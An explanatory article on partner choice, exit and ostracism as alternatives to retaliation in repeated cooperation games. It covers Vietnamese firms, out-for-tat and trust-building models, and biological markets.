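# Partner choice, ostracism and exit as alternatives to retaliation

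## Leaving and retaliating as answers to a defector

Partner choice, ostracism and exit are ways of dealing with someone who takes the benefits of cooperation and gives little or nothing back. Most of the classic theory of cooperation is about retaliation, but a person who has lost out to such a partner can also stop dealing with the offender, look for somebody better, or get others to shut the offender out. Economists study these responses among merchants without access to courts, biologists study them among organisms that trade food and services, and computer scientists have begun to study them among software agents. The usual terms come from game theory, where a cooperator gives something up to benefit the other side and a defector takes the benefit without giving anything up.

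A wholesaler in Ho Chi Minh City in the 1990s who paid a supplier for good cloth and received bad cloth was unlikely to sue. *Private Order Under Dysfunctional Public Order* (2000) reports that only 9 per cent of surveyed managers of young Vietnamese firms believed they could use the courts to enforce a contract with a customer or supplier, compared with 73 per cent in Poland and 55 per cent in Ukraine. The wholesaler could cheat the supplier back by taking the next delivery without paying, or spend money to hurt him, for example by selling at a loss in a market where he also sold. She could also buy her cloth elsewhere or warn the other wholesalers.

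Vietnamese firms sometimes left a defector and sometimes retaliated. The economists McMillan and Woodruff (1999) report in *Dispute Prevention without Courts in Vietnam* that the threat of losing future business only partly held agreements together, because firms were often willing to renegotiate after a breach. Firms also checked their partners beforehand, and occasionally a whole business community acted against an offender. In a press release on Newswise, McMillan made the stronger claim that entrepreneurs stay honest because the other side might "stop dealing altogether". The two accounts are slightly at odds, since a threat that firms often don't carry out should not be a strong deterrent.

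### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

The standard model of the supplier's temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. Its simplest version is the donation game, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* uses as the basic model of reciprocity. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector pays nothing. If b is 3 and c is 1, two cooperators get 3 − 1 = 2 each, and two defectors get 0. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 3. Defecting is therefore worth 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does (3 rather than 2, or 0 rather than −1), but two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

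In this game, a player who always cooperates has no way to stop her losses to a steady defector. She loses 1 and he gains 3 in every round, so after ten rounds she has −10 and he has 30.

Repeated games allow a better rule, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. According to the review *Game theory in biology*, Rapoport and Chammah mentioned the rule briefly in a 1965 book on experiments with students; biological work on reciprocity took off with an article by Trivers in 1971 and another by Axelrod and Hamilton in 1981. Against a steady defector, a tit-for-tat player loses 1 in the first round and nothing after that. Suppose a tit-for-tat player and a partner meet again with probability w after each round. A partner who always cooperates can expect 2 + 2w + 2w² + …, which sums to 2/(1 − w). A partner who always defects gets 3 in the first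 round and 0 after that. Cooperating yields more when 2/(1 − w) exceeds 3, that is, when w is above 1/3. For other payoffs the threshold is c/b, so a lower chance of meeting again is enough when the favour takes less from the giver or benefits the receiver more.

Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first copies it in the round after that, and they keep alternating between payoffs of 3 and −1. Each averages 1 per round instead of the 2 they would get by both cooperating. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that, over a long run with further mistakes, such a pair earns no more than two players who choose at random. With these payoffs, random players also average 1. A more generous version of the rule, which ignores some defections, avoids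 getting stuck in this cycle.

### What retaliation costs

Retaliation here means either defecting back, as tit-for-tat does, or costly punishment, in which the victim gives up some of its own payoff to reduce the offender's. Both require the offender to still be around. The c/b threshold applies to the chance of meeting again, so a supplier who expects to disappear after one delivery has no reason to care what his customer would have done next time.

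Retaliation can also start a feud. In *I Dare You to Punish Me*, Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012) gave students a cooperation game followed by five rounds in which they could fine each other. Each unit spent on a fine took three from the target. The experimenters counted a feud whenever one player punished another, the other punished back, and the first punished again. Groups of four produced 71 feuds, about one per group in each period of play. Pairs produced 12, or roughly one per pair every nine periods. A feud followed 23 per cent of the fines that contributors imposed on non-contributors, and about half of other fines, which the target could more easily resent as unfair. Group players who took part in feuds earned €10.44 on average, and those who stayed out of them earned €17.05. The experiment did not assign students to feud, so part of that gap may reflect what sort of player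 gets into one. Despite the feuds, the share of group members who contributed rose from 48 to 72 per cent over three periods. The rarity of feuds in pairs is also relevant to the wholesaler and her supplier, who are a pair.

Fear of a feud can also stop people from punishing at all. In a pilot for *To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015), a study of dice games, players could fine or reward a partner they were about to meet again. Almost no one did either, and players explained afterwards that they expected a punished partner to retaliate in the next round.

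Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, reserve that word for acts that leave the punisher worse off, at least for a time. They stress that in groups the punisher bears this loss alone while everyone shares the improvement. If the wholesaler spends a month's profit on punishing her supplier and he improves, all his customers get better cloth. Each of them would rather someone else punished him, so the free-rider problem recurs in the punishment itself.

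Punishment may not teach a defector to cooperate. Raihani and Bshary reviewed two-player experiments and found that people become more cooperative towards a partner who cooperates, but that fining them has no further effect once this is taken into account. People who can tell who fined them often retaliate. Raihani and Bshary also suspect that laboratory games overstate people's appetite for punishment because the games offer few other ways to respond. Outside the laboratory, people more often withhold help, keep their distance, or expel the offender.

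Unlike leaving, retaliation can save the relationship. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow et al., 2012), people whose partner defected in the first round were far more likely to cooperate with that partner later if they punished the defection than if they let it go. Those who punished were about as likely to cooperate later as people whose partner had cooperated from the start. The punishers seem to have been bargaining with partners they meant to keep.

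### Exit, refusal, partner choice and ostracism

The alternatives to retaliation are easy to confuse because each leaves somebody without a trading partner. In *exit*, one player ends a relationship and seeks another partner, or none. The wholesaler who closes her account with the supplier has exited. *Refusal to deal* happens before a relationship begins, as when a second wholesaler, whom the supplier approaches next, declines his first offer. *Partner choice* means comparing the available partners and selecting among them, and it includes both exit and refusal. A buyer who leaves an honest supplier for a better one is also exercising partner choice, although nobody has defected. In *ostracism*, many individuals exclude one, either by a vote or because they all refuse to deal.

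| Response | Who decides | What they must know | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | The victim alone | How this partner has behaved towards them | The victim, who has to search or go without |
| Refusal to deal | Anyone the defector approaches | Something about a partner they have not yet dealt with | The refuser, who may be turning down a good deal |
| Partner choice | Each player, among partners willing to accept them | How the candidates compare | The chooser, in time and effort spent on comparing |
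| Ostracism | A group | Who the offender is, and whether the others will keep to the exclusion | Every member who gives up dealing with the target |

Exit requires the least knowledge. The wholesaler has seen the cloth herself and needs no one's agreement to leave. Everyone else in the table relies on information from elsewhere, which may be wrong or may never arrive. When a group ostracizes someone, one member can also quietly keep trading with the outcast.

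### Partner control and partner choice

Biologists distinguish partner choice from *partner control*, which means changing a current partner's behaviour through reward or retaliation, as in tit-for-tat. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, call the older theory a set of "partner control models without outside options", because its players can neither leave nor look for other partners. They argue that after decades of research, biologists have found few convincing cases in nature of cooperation that rests on repeated play alone, but many of cooperation among individuals that can choose their partners.

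People judge an offence differently when deciding whether to leave than when deciding whether to punish. Martin and Cushman had one student, the roller, divide $4 by choosing one of two dice and throwing it. The fair die gave an even split two times in three and everything to the roller otherwise; the selfish die had the odds reversed. A roller could therefore mean well and still leave the other student, the responder, with nothing. Some responders could raise or lower the roller's earnings by up to $2, and others could stay with the roller for another round or switch. Of the 31 who could switch, 24 took account of which die the roller had picked, and only 8 of how it landed. Of the 31 who could change the roller's earnings, 14 took account of the choice of die and 14 of the result. Martin and Cushman propose that someone deciding whether to stay wants to predict the partner's next move,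 for which intentions are the better guide, whereas punishment evolved to teach, and punishing even an accident can do that. The samples were small, and the difference between the two groups in attention to results was significant only after the researchers excluded responders who had answered the same way in every case. When they added the rollers' hypothetical answers, the difference was significant with or without that exclusion.

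Fourteen of 27 rollers chose the fair die when the responder could leave, compared with 5 of 28 when the responder could fine or reward them. The experimenters carried out the fines and rewards only one time in twelve, so this difference does not establish that people fear abandonment more than fines. Martin and Cushman suggest that this might be true in ordinary life because a fine is over once the offender has paid it, while the losses from exclusion can keep accumulating.

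### Exit as a sanction

So leaving can discipline a partner as well as protect the one who leaves. Hammerstein and Noë treat partner choice as an extension of partner control because desertion affects the partner left behind much as a defection would. In the numbers used above, a supplier who cheats a loyal customer gets 3 instead of 2. If she leaves and nobody else will buy from him, he then loses 2 in every round that they would have traded, the same amount he would lose under tit-for-tat.

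The calculation changes if the supplier can find other customers. If he immediately replaces each customer with another who knows nothing about him, he collects 3 in every round and does better than an honest supplier. This strategy is called defect-and-run. Tit-for-tat does not stop it, because he leaves before the customer can retaliate. If he had to stay, he could not cheat anyone else while he was dealing with her. Her exit frees them both, and he can then cheat the next customer. Whether exit protects anyone other than the person who leaves depends on what happens to the defector afterwards.

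*Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (Arai, Tooby and Cosmides, 2022) says that leaving is most favoured when there are many cooperative partners to choose from, nothing is lost by switching, and information about reputations is freely available. Real settings fall short of each condition to different degrees, and whether exit is better than retaliation depends on how far short they fall.

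The *outside option* is what a player can expect after leaving, whether from a new partner or from being alone. Suppose the wholesaler and her supplier are stuck in mutual defection, earning 0 per round, and a share p of the other suppliers are honest. A first deal with one of them, picked at random, is worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. Leaving is therefore better than staying if more than a third of them are honest, even without counting later rounds with a good one. If few are honest, she may do better to try to reform her current supplier. The supplier has an outside option too, and the better it is, the more she risks losing him by retaliating. Arai and colleagues had American and Japanese participants share points with a simulated partner, who sometimes fined those returning less than half. Among people who had kept the larger share for themselves, 53.5 per cent of those fined wanted a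 new partner, against 31 per cent of those not fined. The effect was strongest among people who had returned 40 per cent, close to an equal outcome, and was not significant among outright defectors, so punishment mostly drove away partners worth keeping.

The *cost of changing partner* affects both the defector and the victim. If the supplier has to sit idle for one round between customers, defect-and-run earns him 3 every second round, an average of 1.5, which is less than the 2 he would earn by keeping one customer. Haggard, McMillan and Woodruff, in *Trust and Search in Vietnam's Emerging Private Sector*, argue that Vietnamese firms managed without reliable law because partners were hard to find, and a firm that can't find another partner keeps its agreements. Consistent with this, McMillan and Woodruff, in *Inter-Firm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, found that firms gave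 credit to customers who would have had trouble finding another supplier. But the same scarcity hurts the victim. If half the suppliers are honest, the wholesaler's first deal elsewhere is worth 0.5 on average, so a search that costs more than this is worthwhile only if the new relationship lasts.

The last factor is *what new partners know*. According to the Newswise release, managers in Vietnam met regularly in teahouses and bars to exchange information, so a wholesaler's complaint could reach the supplier's next customer before he did. If it does, the supplier has worse alternatives to her business, and losing it is expensive for him. If it does not, he loses only the time it takes to find another buyer, who then pays for the next load of bad cloth.

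## Models in which players can leave a partner

Since the late 1980s, economists, sociologists and biologists have studied versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either player may leave after any round and find a new partner. Players without a partner enter the *matching pool*, where new pairs form at random before the next round. Many of these models also assume that players know nothing about a new partner's past, so any cooperation that exit sustains in them does not depend on gossip.

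### Out-for-tat and other early models

Schuessler (1989), in *Exit Threats and Cooperation under Anonymity*, ran a contest between strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players could leave after each game. The strategies had no memory, and players could not identify defectors or trace those who had left. Cooperation among self-interested players could still emerge, and Schuessler concluded that it is much more robust than most game theorists and sociologists had realised. Vanberg and Congleton also examined exit in *Rationality, Morality, and Exit* (1992). The EdK-Group, in *Exit, Anonymity and the Chances of Egoistical Cooperation*, later repeated Schuessler's exercise with a wider set of strategies and found that a good deal of cooperation survived. Depending on the strategy, players stayed with defectors and tried to improve them, left quickly, or tried to profit from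 the way the search for partners was likely to unfold.

*Out-for-tat* is the simplest rule for a cooperator who can leave. The player always cooperates, staying with a partner who cooperates and leaving one who defects instead of defecting in return. The name appears in the title of a 1993 article by Hayashi. Aktipis's 2004 "walk away" model applies a similar rule in a spatial setting, where players leave a partner by moving elsewhere.

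Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, modelled populations of 30 players, each of which kept a running score of how well it had done against each of the others. A player offered games to the partner with the best score and refused offers from any whose score was too low. Most populations evolved nearly full cooperation, and they did so more often than populations with random pairing. But in a population of 30, a defector that moves from partner to partner soon runs out of players it has not met, which would not happen in a large anonymous population.

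### Why nobody can safely cooperate from the first round

This example uses the earlier payoffs, b = 3 and c = 1, but w is now the probability that chance does not separate a pair after a round. With w = 0.8, two players who want to stay together play five rounds on average.

In a population of out-for-tat players, everyone earns 2 per round. A single newcomer who plays defect-and-run earns 3, so his strategy spreads. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove more generally that a population in which every player opens with cooperation is not in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that somebody could gain by switching strategy. This rules out tit-for-tat as well, which could resist defection without exit as long as w was above 1/3, but cannot do so at any value of w once players can leave.

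But defect-and-run becomes less profitable as it spreads. Out-for-tat players who find each other stay together and rarely need a new partner, while defect-and-run players return to the matching pool after every round. With the numbers above, if defect-and-run players are a quarter of the population, they are half of the pool. Half of their matches are then with one another and earn nothing, so they average 1.5 per round, the same as out-for-tat players. If defect-and-run players become slightly more common than this, they earn less than out-for-tat players and their share falls; if they become rarer, their share rises. Out-for-tat players die out only when they are less than a quarter of the population. A lone defector therefore always gains, but a cooperative majority can survive him, which may partly explain why Schuessler's contest turned out so well for cooperators.

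Even this balance is vulnerable to a third kind of player, who defects in the first round, stays only if the partner has also defected and stayed, and then cooperates. Against the first two kinds, she earns the same as a defect-and-run player. But when she meets someone like herself, the two go on to cooperate and average 1.6 per round, more than anyone else earns.

### The trust-building phase

Her opening round of defection is the shortest possible *trust-building phase*, a stretch at the start of a relationship with little or no cooperation. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that a whole population of such players can be in equilibrium. For the wholesaler and a new supplier, the phase might be a first month in which neither gives the other credit. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the label is a little odd for a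 period of mutual defection. In their view, the trust comes from staying in the expectation of later cooperation.

The initial phase of defection works because a defector who keeps changing partners has to repeat it with each one. Suppose that everyone defects for one round and then cooperates until chance separates the pair. In any round, a fifth of the pairs are new and earn 0, and the rest earn 2 per player, so the average is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. A defect-and-run player also earns 0 in the first round. With probability 0.8 the pair reaches a second round, in which he takes 3 and leaves. He averages 2.4 per partner over 1.8 rounds, or 1.33 per round. Waiting until the third round to cheat raises this to 1.44, still less than 1.6.

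The same comparison gives the general threshold. With c set to 1, residents average w(b − 1) per round. The defect-and-run player averages wb/(1 + w). Residents do better when

w(b − 1) > wb/(1 + w),

which simplifies to w > 1/(b − 1). For b = 3, relationships must have a better than even chance of surviving each round.

If they are shorter-lived than that, the opening phase has to be longer. At w = 0.4, one round of mutual defection is not enough, because residents would average 0.80 and a defect-and-run player 0.86. With two rounds, the figures are 0.32 and 0.31, so cooperation barely holds, and residents earn about a sixth of what two cooperators could. In the working paper of the same title, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024) give the condition for a phase of any length. As the phase gets longer, the required w falls towards 1/b, the threshold for tit-for-tat when nobody can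 leave. Exit therefore delays cooperation but does not narrow the conditions under which it is possible.

This delay lowers honest players' payoffs even when there are no defectors. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2025), in *Conventions in Repeated Games with Endogenous Separation*, argue that this loss is unavoidable in any game of this kind, not only the prisoner's dilemma. A player who breaks a convention can escape the partner's punishment by leaving, so the deterrent has to be a loss at the start of every new partnership. Everyone has to bear it because nobody can tell why a stranger is looking for a partner. They also prove that the loss becomes negligible when relationships last long enough. In the example above, raising w to 0.99 brings the residents' average to 1.98.

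Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara found equilibria with some cooperation in first rounds, in which players who cooperate immediately coexist with slow starters, who begin by defecting. In their numerical example, the stable mixture contains about 88 per cent immediate cooperators, and everybody earns more than in a population that builds trust first. The risk of next meeting a slow starter, who would exploit her, discourages an immediate cooperator from giving up a good partner. These equilibria require high payoffs. With b = 3 and c = 1, slow starters earn more at every mixture, so the immediate cooperators disappear.

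### How exit affects the evolution of cooperation

Although exit rules out full cooperation and adds a delay, Graser and colleagues found that more cooperation evolved with exit than without it when strategies were free to change. They simulated populations of 100 players under both conditions.

Each player in the simulations follows a finite state automaton, which is a set of states joined by arrows. Each state specifies whether the player cooperates, defects or, in the runs with exit, leaves. The arrows specify the next state for each possible move by the partner. The trust-building player needs three states. In the first she defects, in the second she cooperates as long as her partner does, and if he defects she moves to the third and leaves. She starts again from the first state with every new partner. Mutations add or remove states, redirect arrows and change actions, so a population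 can eventually reach any strategy of this type. Players with higher payoffs have more offspring.

No strategy persists forever in this setting, because of a process called *indirect invasion*. If everyone plays tit-for-tat in a world without exit, nobody defects, so mutants that cooperate but cannot punish do as well as everyone else and may take over by chance. Defectors can then invade unpunished. The same can happen to a population that punishes by leaving, because mutants that have lost the ability to leave are at no disadvantage as long as nobody defects.

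Cooperation can also replace defection in two steps. Without exit, the first step is a mutant who would cooperate if someone else began, and the second is a mutant who does begin. The second mutant does better than the rest only if relationships last long enough. Exit allows another route, which starts with a player who defects and then leaves. In a population where everyone defects, she does no worse than the rest. If such players take over, every partnership lasts a single round. A trust-building player can then recognise her own kind because only they stay for the second round, and she can start cooperating with them at no risk from the others. Cooperators can therefore enter this population at any value of w.

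The simulated populations therefore kept moving between cooperation and defection, and average cooperation depended on how long they spent in each. They escaped universal defection sooner when players could leave a partner. Populations that punished by leaving could also sustain cooperation for longer.

Graser and colleagues ran the comparison for benefit-to-cost ratios from 1 to 6 and values of w from 0.01 to 0.95, almost 2,500 combinations. Cooperation was at least as high with exit as without it at every combination. Averaged over the grid, it was 42 per cent higher with exit. They warn against attaching deeper meaning to this number, because it depends on their somewhat arbitrary decision to stop at a ratio of 6. The difference would have been larger had they stopped at 5 and slightly smaller had they stopped at 7. The figure is also a relative increase over an average that includes many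 combinations in which cooperation has little or no chance. The direction of the effect is more certain, since it held across the grid and did not depend on the details of how strategies mutated.

### Leaving compared with permanent defection

Players who can leave a partner can also retaliate, so more cooperation in a world with exit does not show that leaving is the better response. Graser and colleagues therefore compare two strategies that differ only in how they punish. Both defect in the first round and then cooperate. If the partner defects after that, the *leaver* returns to the matching pool, while the *retaliator* stays and defects until chance separates them.

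A single unconditional defector never cooperates and never chooses to leave a partner. In a population of leavers with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.8, he earns 0 in the first round with each partner and 3 in the second if the pair lasts that long, and then the partner leaves. He averages 1.33 per round, the same as he would with defect-and-run. In a population of retaliators, he can also earn 3 once per match, but he is then stuck with a partner who gives him nothing. His expected earnings of 2.4 per match are spread over an average of five rounds, or 0.48 per round.

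| One unconditional defector among… | Leavers | Retaliators |
|---|---|---|
| Defector's earnings per round | 1.33 | 0.48 |
| Average rounds each partner spends with him | 1.8 | 5 |
| Average loss to each partner, compared with earning the usual 1.6 per round | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| Partners he exploits in 100 rounds | 44 | 16 |
| Total loss to his partners in 100 rounds | 204 | 176 |

Leaving a defector is much better than retaliating for the person who has just met him, but worse for the next person he meets. A retaliator keeps him occupied to her own detriment, while a leaver avoids three rounds with him and sends him back into the pool. Among leavers, he exploits nearly three times as many people as he does among retaliators and does slightly more damage in total, although he does less to each person.

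The retaliator's service to others is greatly limited, however, because she can hold only a defector who is willing to stay. A defect-and-run player leaves her after the second round, as he would leave anyone, and so also earns 1.33 in a population of retaliators. The figure of 0.48 applies to a defector who could leave but doesn't.

### Assortment as defectors become common

The comparison changes once defectors are no longer rare. Leavers who meet each other stay together, while a defector loses his partner whenever he exploits one. He therefore returns to the pool more often than a leaver does, and he increasingly meets other defectors there. When 5 per cent of the population are defectors, they make up 10 per cent of the pool. When half the population are defectors, they spend 74 per cent of their rounds with one another, and leavers spend only 26 per cent of theirs with defectors. This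 *assortment* arises even though nobody can recognise a defector in advance. Retaliators produce no assortment because they keep whatever partner they have, so when half the population defects, everyone spends half of all rounds with defectors.

Assortment matters because evolution depends on how much cooperators earn relative to defectors. When defectors are very rare, leavers earn only 0.27 per round more than defectors, while retaliators earn 1.12 more. When defectors are half of the population, leavers earn 1.06 and defectors 0.35, a difference of 0.71. If the other half are retaliators instead, they earn 0.72 and defectors 0.24, a difference of 0.48. Leavers have the larger advantage once defectors pass about 30 per cent of the population. Leavers also start to increase against defectors from a share of about 5 per cent, while retaliators need 12.5 per cent.

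Graser and colleagues describe this reversal somewhat differently, writing that once defectors are common, leavers reduce the defectors' payoff more than retaliators do. Their formulas do not quite support this. A defector earns more among leavers than among retaliators at every mixture, including the half-and-half case above. Assortment helps the leavers by reducing the time they waste on defectors.

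Leavers are also harder than retaliators to invade indirectly. Suppose naive players, who cooperate after the first round whatever their partner does, have begun to spread by luck in a cooperative population, and a defector then appears. If the other residents are leavers, the naive players lose ground because they stay with the defector while the leavers get away. If the defectors eventually die out, fewer naive players remain to make the next invasion easy. Retaliators stay with defectors just as naive players do, so defectors are less effective at weeding out naive players in a population of retaliators. When mutations are so rare that the naive players have always either taken over or vanished before a defector appears, leavers and retaliators are equally vulnerable. In a smaller simulation with 40 players and only these four strategies, more frequent mutation favoured the leavers, until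 it became frequent enough to overwhelm selection.

Leavers and retaliators can also compete directly in a population that includes unconditional defectors. A cooperator whose partner has just defected earns 0 per round until the match ends if she stays and retaliates. Leaving is worse only if a fresh start is worth less than 0, which, with the numbers used here, requires defectors to make up more than 91 per cent of the matching pool. But an unconditional defector never earns less than 0 in any round and sometimes earns 3, so if cooperators' fresh starts have a negative payoff on average, defectors are earning more than cooperators and cooperation is already declining. In the working paper, Graser and colleagues prove that this holds for every b and w and for trust-building phases of any length, so leaving earns more than retaliating wherever cooperation is going to prevail.

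Leavers gain part of that advantage at the retaliators' expense. In a mixed population, each retaliator who stays with a defector until the match ends keeps him out of the pool, which benefits leavers looking for partners, though they contribute nothing. Raihani and Bshary describe the same free-rider problem for punishment in groups rather than pairs. The comparison also includes only unconditional defectors, who never start cooperating. Staying would be worth more with partners who might return to cooperating after a punishment.

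### Costly search, information and mistakes

Rematching in these models is immediate and carries no penalty, which helps both victims and defectors. In *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, Khodarinova and Webb study the opposite case, in which a player who leaves never finds another partner and receives a fixed payoff for living alone in every later round. Their payoffs are slightly different, with 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for exploiting a cooperator. If the payoff for living alone is above 3, everyone ends up alone. If it is below 1, leaving is pointless and the game behaves like the ordinary one. If it is between 1 and 3 and players survive long enough, conditional cooperators who leave after a defection can hold off defectors while cooperating from the first round. They don't need a trust-building phase because a defector can exploit only one person.

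Cooperators and defectors can coexist when players live somewhat shorter lives. If living alone has a payoff of 2.5 and players survive each round with probability 0.75, the stable population is seven eighths conditional cooperators and one eighth defectors. About 77 per cent of individuals then live in cooperative partnerships and 22 per cent live alone.

Applied to the payoffs used above, with w = 0.8, this reasoning gives a test for whether partners can cooperate from the first round. A cooperator earns 2 per round for an average of five rounds, or 10 in all. A defector earns 3 in the first round and then, for an average of four more rounds, whatever a player can expect after the partnership ends. Defecting earns less than cooperating if that later payoff is below 1.75 per round. If players can rematch freely and new partners cooperate immediately, it is 2, so defecting earns more. A round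 of trust-building at the start of each new partnership lowers it to 1.6, which is enough to make cooperating the better choice.

Search costs can also make defect-and-run less profitable. If players must wait one round between partners, defect-and-run earns only 1.5 per round, as in the earlier example of the idle supplier. Immediate cooperators who face the same wait average 1.67, since they also lose partners by chance. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara note that economists have long analysed unemployment in this way, as a cost to workers who are caught shirking and have to start again.

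Graser and colleagues assume that players know nothing of a new partner's past because they wanted to isolate the effect of leaving. They expect that more information would strengthen this effect. Some earlier models, including those of Hayashi and Yamagishi, do let players learn about one another's past. Even poor information can help. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, players who have reached the cooperative stage of a relationship can write their partner a letter of reference. Nobody can check what the letter says, but its existence shortens the trust-building phase with the recipient's next partner, probably because having a letter is evidence that the recipient stayed with somebody long enough to get one.

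More seriously, the simulations of Graser and colleagues leave out mistakes, so players always carry out the move they intend. The researchers cite a result that very small error rates have very small effects on which strategies evolve, but it reveals little about errors as common as late deliveries or misunderstood orders. A leaver who mistakes an error for a betrayal abandons a good partner, and both have to build trust again with strangers.

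Accidental defections reduce earnings even in a population where every player means to cooperate. If each player defects by accident one time in twenty, leavers' relationships last 3.9 rounds on average instead of 5, and their earnings fall from 1.6 to 1.41 per round. Players who overlooked every accident would earn 1.52. Retaliators who never forgive do worst, at about 1.14, because one accident leads to mutual defection until chance separates the pair. Accidents therefore favor forgiving over leaving, and leaving over permanent defection. However, too much forgiveness invites deliberate defections, which a victim cannot distinguish from accidents.

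Simulations by Ashlock and colleagues illustrate how too little forgiveness can end a relationship after one defection. Their payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. Each player began by expecting 3 from every partner, updated her expectation of a partner after each game with him, and refused to play with anyone from whom she expected less than 1.6. In the standard version, the new expectation gave 70 per cent weight to the old one and 30 per cent to the latest payoff. If a cooperator's partner defected, her expectation fell to 2.1 and she would still play with him; a second defection in a row lowered it to 1.47, and she refused him from then on. When the old expectation had a weight of only 40 per cent, a single defection lowered it to 1.2 and ended the relationship.

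Under this stricter setting, some populations got stuck in what the researchers call a "wallflower" state, in which players defected against each other twice and then withdrew from everyone. Mutants who tried to cooperate did even worse, so the isolation could last for many generations. The researchers also let strictness evolve, through either the cut-off or the weight on past experience. Populations typically came to refuse anyone who had defected even once against a cooperator. On average they earned more than populations with random partners, but less than populations given a fixed, more tolerant standard.

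## Models in which partners compete to be chosen

In the models described so far, players accept whatever partner the matching pool gives them and leave if that partner defects. A wholesaler who can compare several suppliers puts more pressure on them, because to keep her business they have to outdo their rivals as well as be honest.

In a *biological market*, organisms exchange goods or services and choose among competing partners. *Biological Markets* (Noë and Hammerstein, 1994) divides the organisms into two classes of trader, each with something the other cannot easily get elsewhere. The classes might be fig trees and the wasps that pollinate them, or males and females of one species. Traders cannot take goods or drive away rivals by force, so they can compete only by offering more.

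Noë and Hammerstein also leave out cheating. They assume that traders can see the quality of an offer before accepting it, and that the quality does not change afterwards. Their theory is about how much partners have to offer to get a deal, whereas models of the prisoner's dilemma are about whether partners keep their side of it. They think cheating is a minor problem in most of the cooperation we see in nature, but concede that this may be because cheating has destroyed the cooperation in which it was a major problem.

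### One bird or two

In their first example, an imaginary snake called the "boa constructor" builds and guards a nest in the desert. An imaginary "shadowbird" lays her eggs in the same nest and shades all the eggs with her tail. On average, two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. The bird could lay six eggs if growing a tail took no resources, but she loses the equivalent of one egg by growing a short tail and three by growing a long one. She has to grow her tail before she looks for a nest.

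If there is only one bird, she should grow a short tail. The snake would prefer a long one, but by the time they meet, the snake can only choose between four surviving eggs and two, so it accepts. The bird ends up with 5 instead of 3.

Now suppose two birds want the same nest, which has room for one. If both have short tails, each has an even chance of getting in and an expected payoff of 3 − 1 = 2. If only one has a long tail, the snake picks that bird, which gets 6 − 3 = 3, and the other gets −1. If both have long tails, each has an expected payoff of 3 − 3 = 0. These payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with a short tail in place of cooperation. Both birds therefore grow long tails, and the snake benefits from their failure to cooperate with each other, because six of its eggs survive instead of four.

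### Supply, demand and the cost of comparing

Noë and Hammerstein then model a market with many traders. Members of class A offer something of fixed value x, such as a nest site or a standard payment. Members of class B produce their goods with either low effort, at a cost c_l, or high effort, at a higher cost c_h. High effort nearly always yields good quality and low effort poor quality, but there are a few exceptions. Because of these exceptions, buyers can choose between goods of different quality even when all producers make the same effort.

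In the first version, comparing is cheap. Each buyer meets a small random group of producers and picks one or none, and everyone left over tries again in the next round. Suppose all producers make little effort. If they are scarcer than buyers, each of them will find a taker eventually, so extra effort is wasted. If there are R producers for every buyer, and R is above 1, a producer gets a deal with a probability of only about 1/R. One who switches to high effort is almost certain to get a deal, though a less profitable one. If producers bear their costs only when they make a deal, the switch pays when R exceeds

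(x − c_l)/(x − c_h),

which is Noë and Hammerstein's critical ratio. With a payment of 6 and costs of 1 and 3, it is 5/3. A hundred wholesalers would have to put up with poor cloth until there were about 167 suppliers. Beyond that number the suppliers have to improve their cloth, although the price has not changed and nobody has punished anyone. Near the critical ratio there is also a range in which either quality is stable, depending on what buyers already insist on.

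In the second version, a buyer meets one producer at a time and incurs a search cost s whenever she rejects an offer. Noë (2016) points out in *How do biological markets compare to the markets of economics?* that economists call such costs transaction costs. With this cost, poor quality can persist even when producers greatly outnumber buyers. A buyer who rejects a poor offer will probably incur s only to see another, so she accepts. Since buyers accept anything, no producer gains by making more effort. Good quality can also be stable if producers outnumber buyers and s is smaller than the difference in value between good and poor goods, because a buyer who meets a rare poor offer then does better to keep looking.

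Better offers can also reduce the supply of available partners. Male bushcrickets give females a nutritious package along with their sperm. Noë and Hammerstein note that a larger package takes longer to make, so fewer males are ready to mate at any one time and females cannot be as choosy.

### When it pays to be choosy

The version in which partners are easy to compare assumes that buyers will compare them. In McNamara, Barta and colleagues' *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation* (2008), choosiness has to evolve along with cooperation. According to Bownds (2008), in *Coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, each player inherits two fixed traits, how cooperative it is and how cooperative a partner must be for it to stay. Neither trait changes in response to what a partner does, so players cannot retaliate by giving less. After each round, a player whose partner is not cooperative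 enough leaves, and both get new partners at random. According to Yam, in *Choosiness for Cooperation*, players do best when the partner does most of the work, but those whose partners keep leaving are worse off because they have to search repeatedly.

Lab News' *Want to keep your partner?* gives two conditions for leaving to be worthwhile: better partners must be available, and there must be enough time left to benefit from one. A small calculation shows how these combine. Suppose a share p of potential partners give d more per round than the current one, a search costs s, and n rounds remain. Searching once brings an expected gain of p × d × n, so it is worthwhile if

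p × d × n > s.

If a tenth of the other players give 3 per round instead of 1, and each search costs 1, a player should leave her partner when more than five rounds remain. If only one in a hundred is that generous, she should leave only when more than 50 remain. If everybody gives the same amount, she gains nothing by switching and should never leave, however stingy her partner is.

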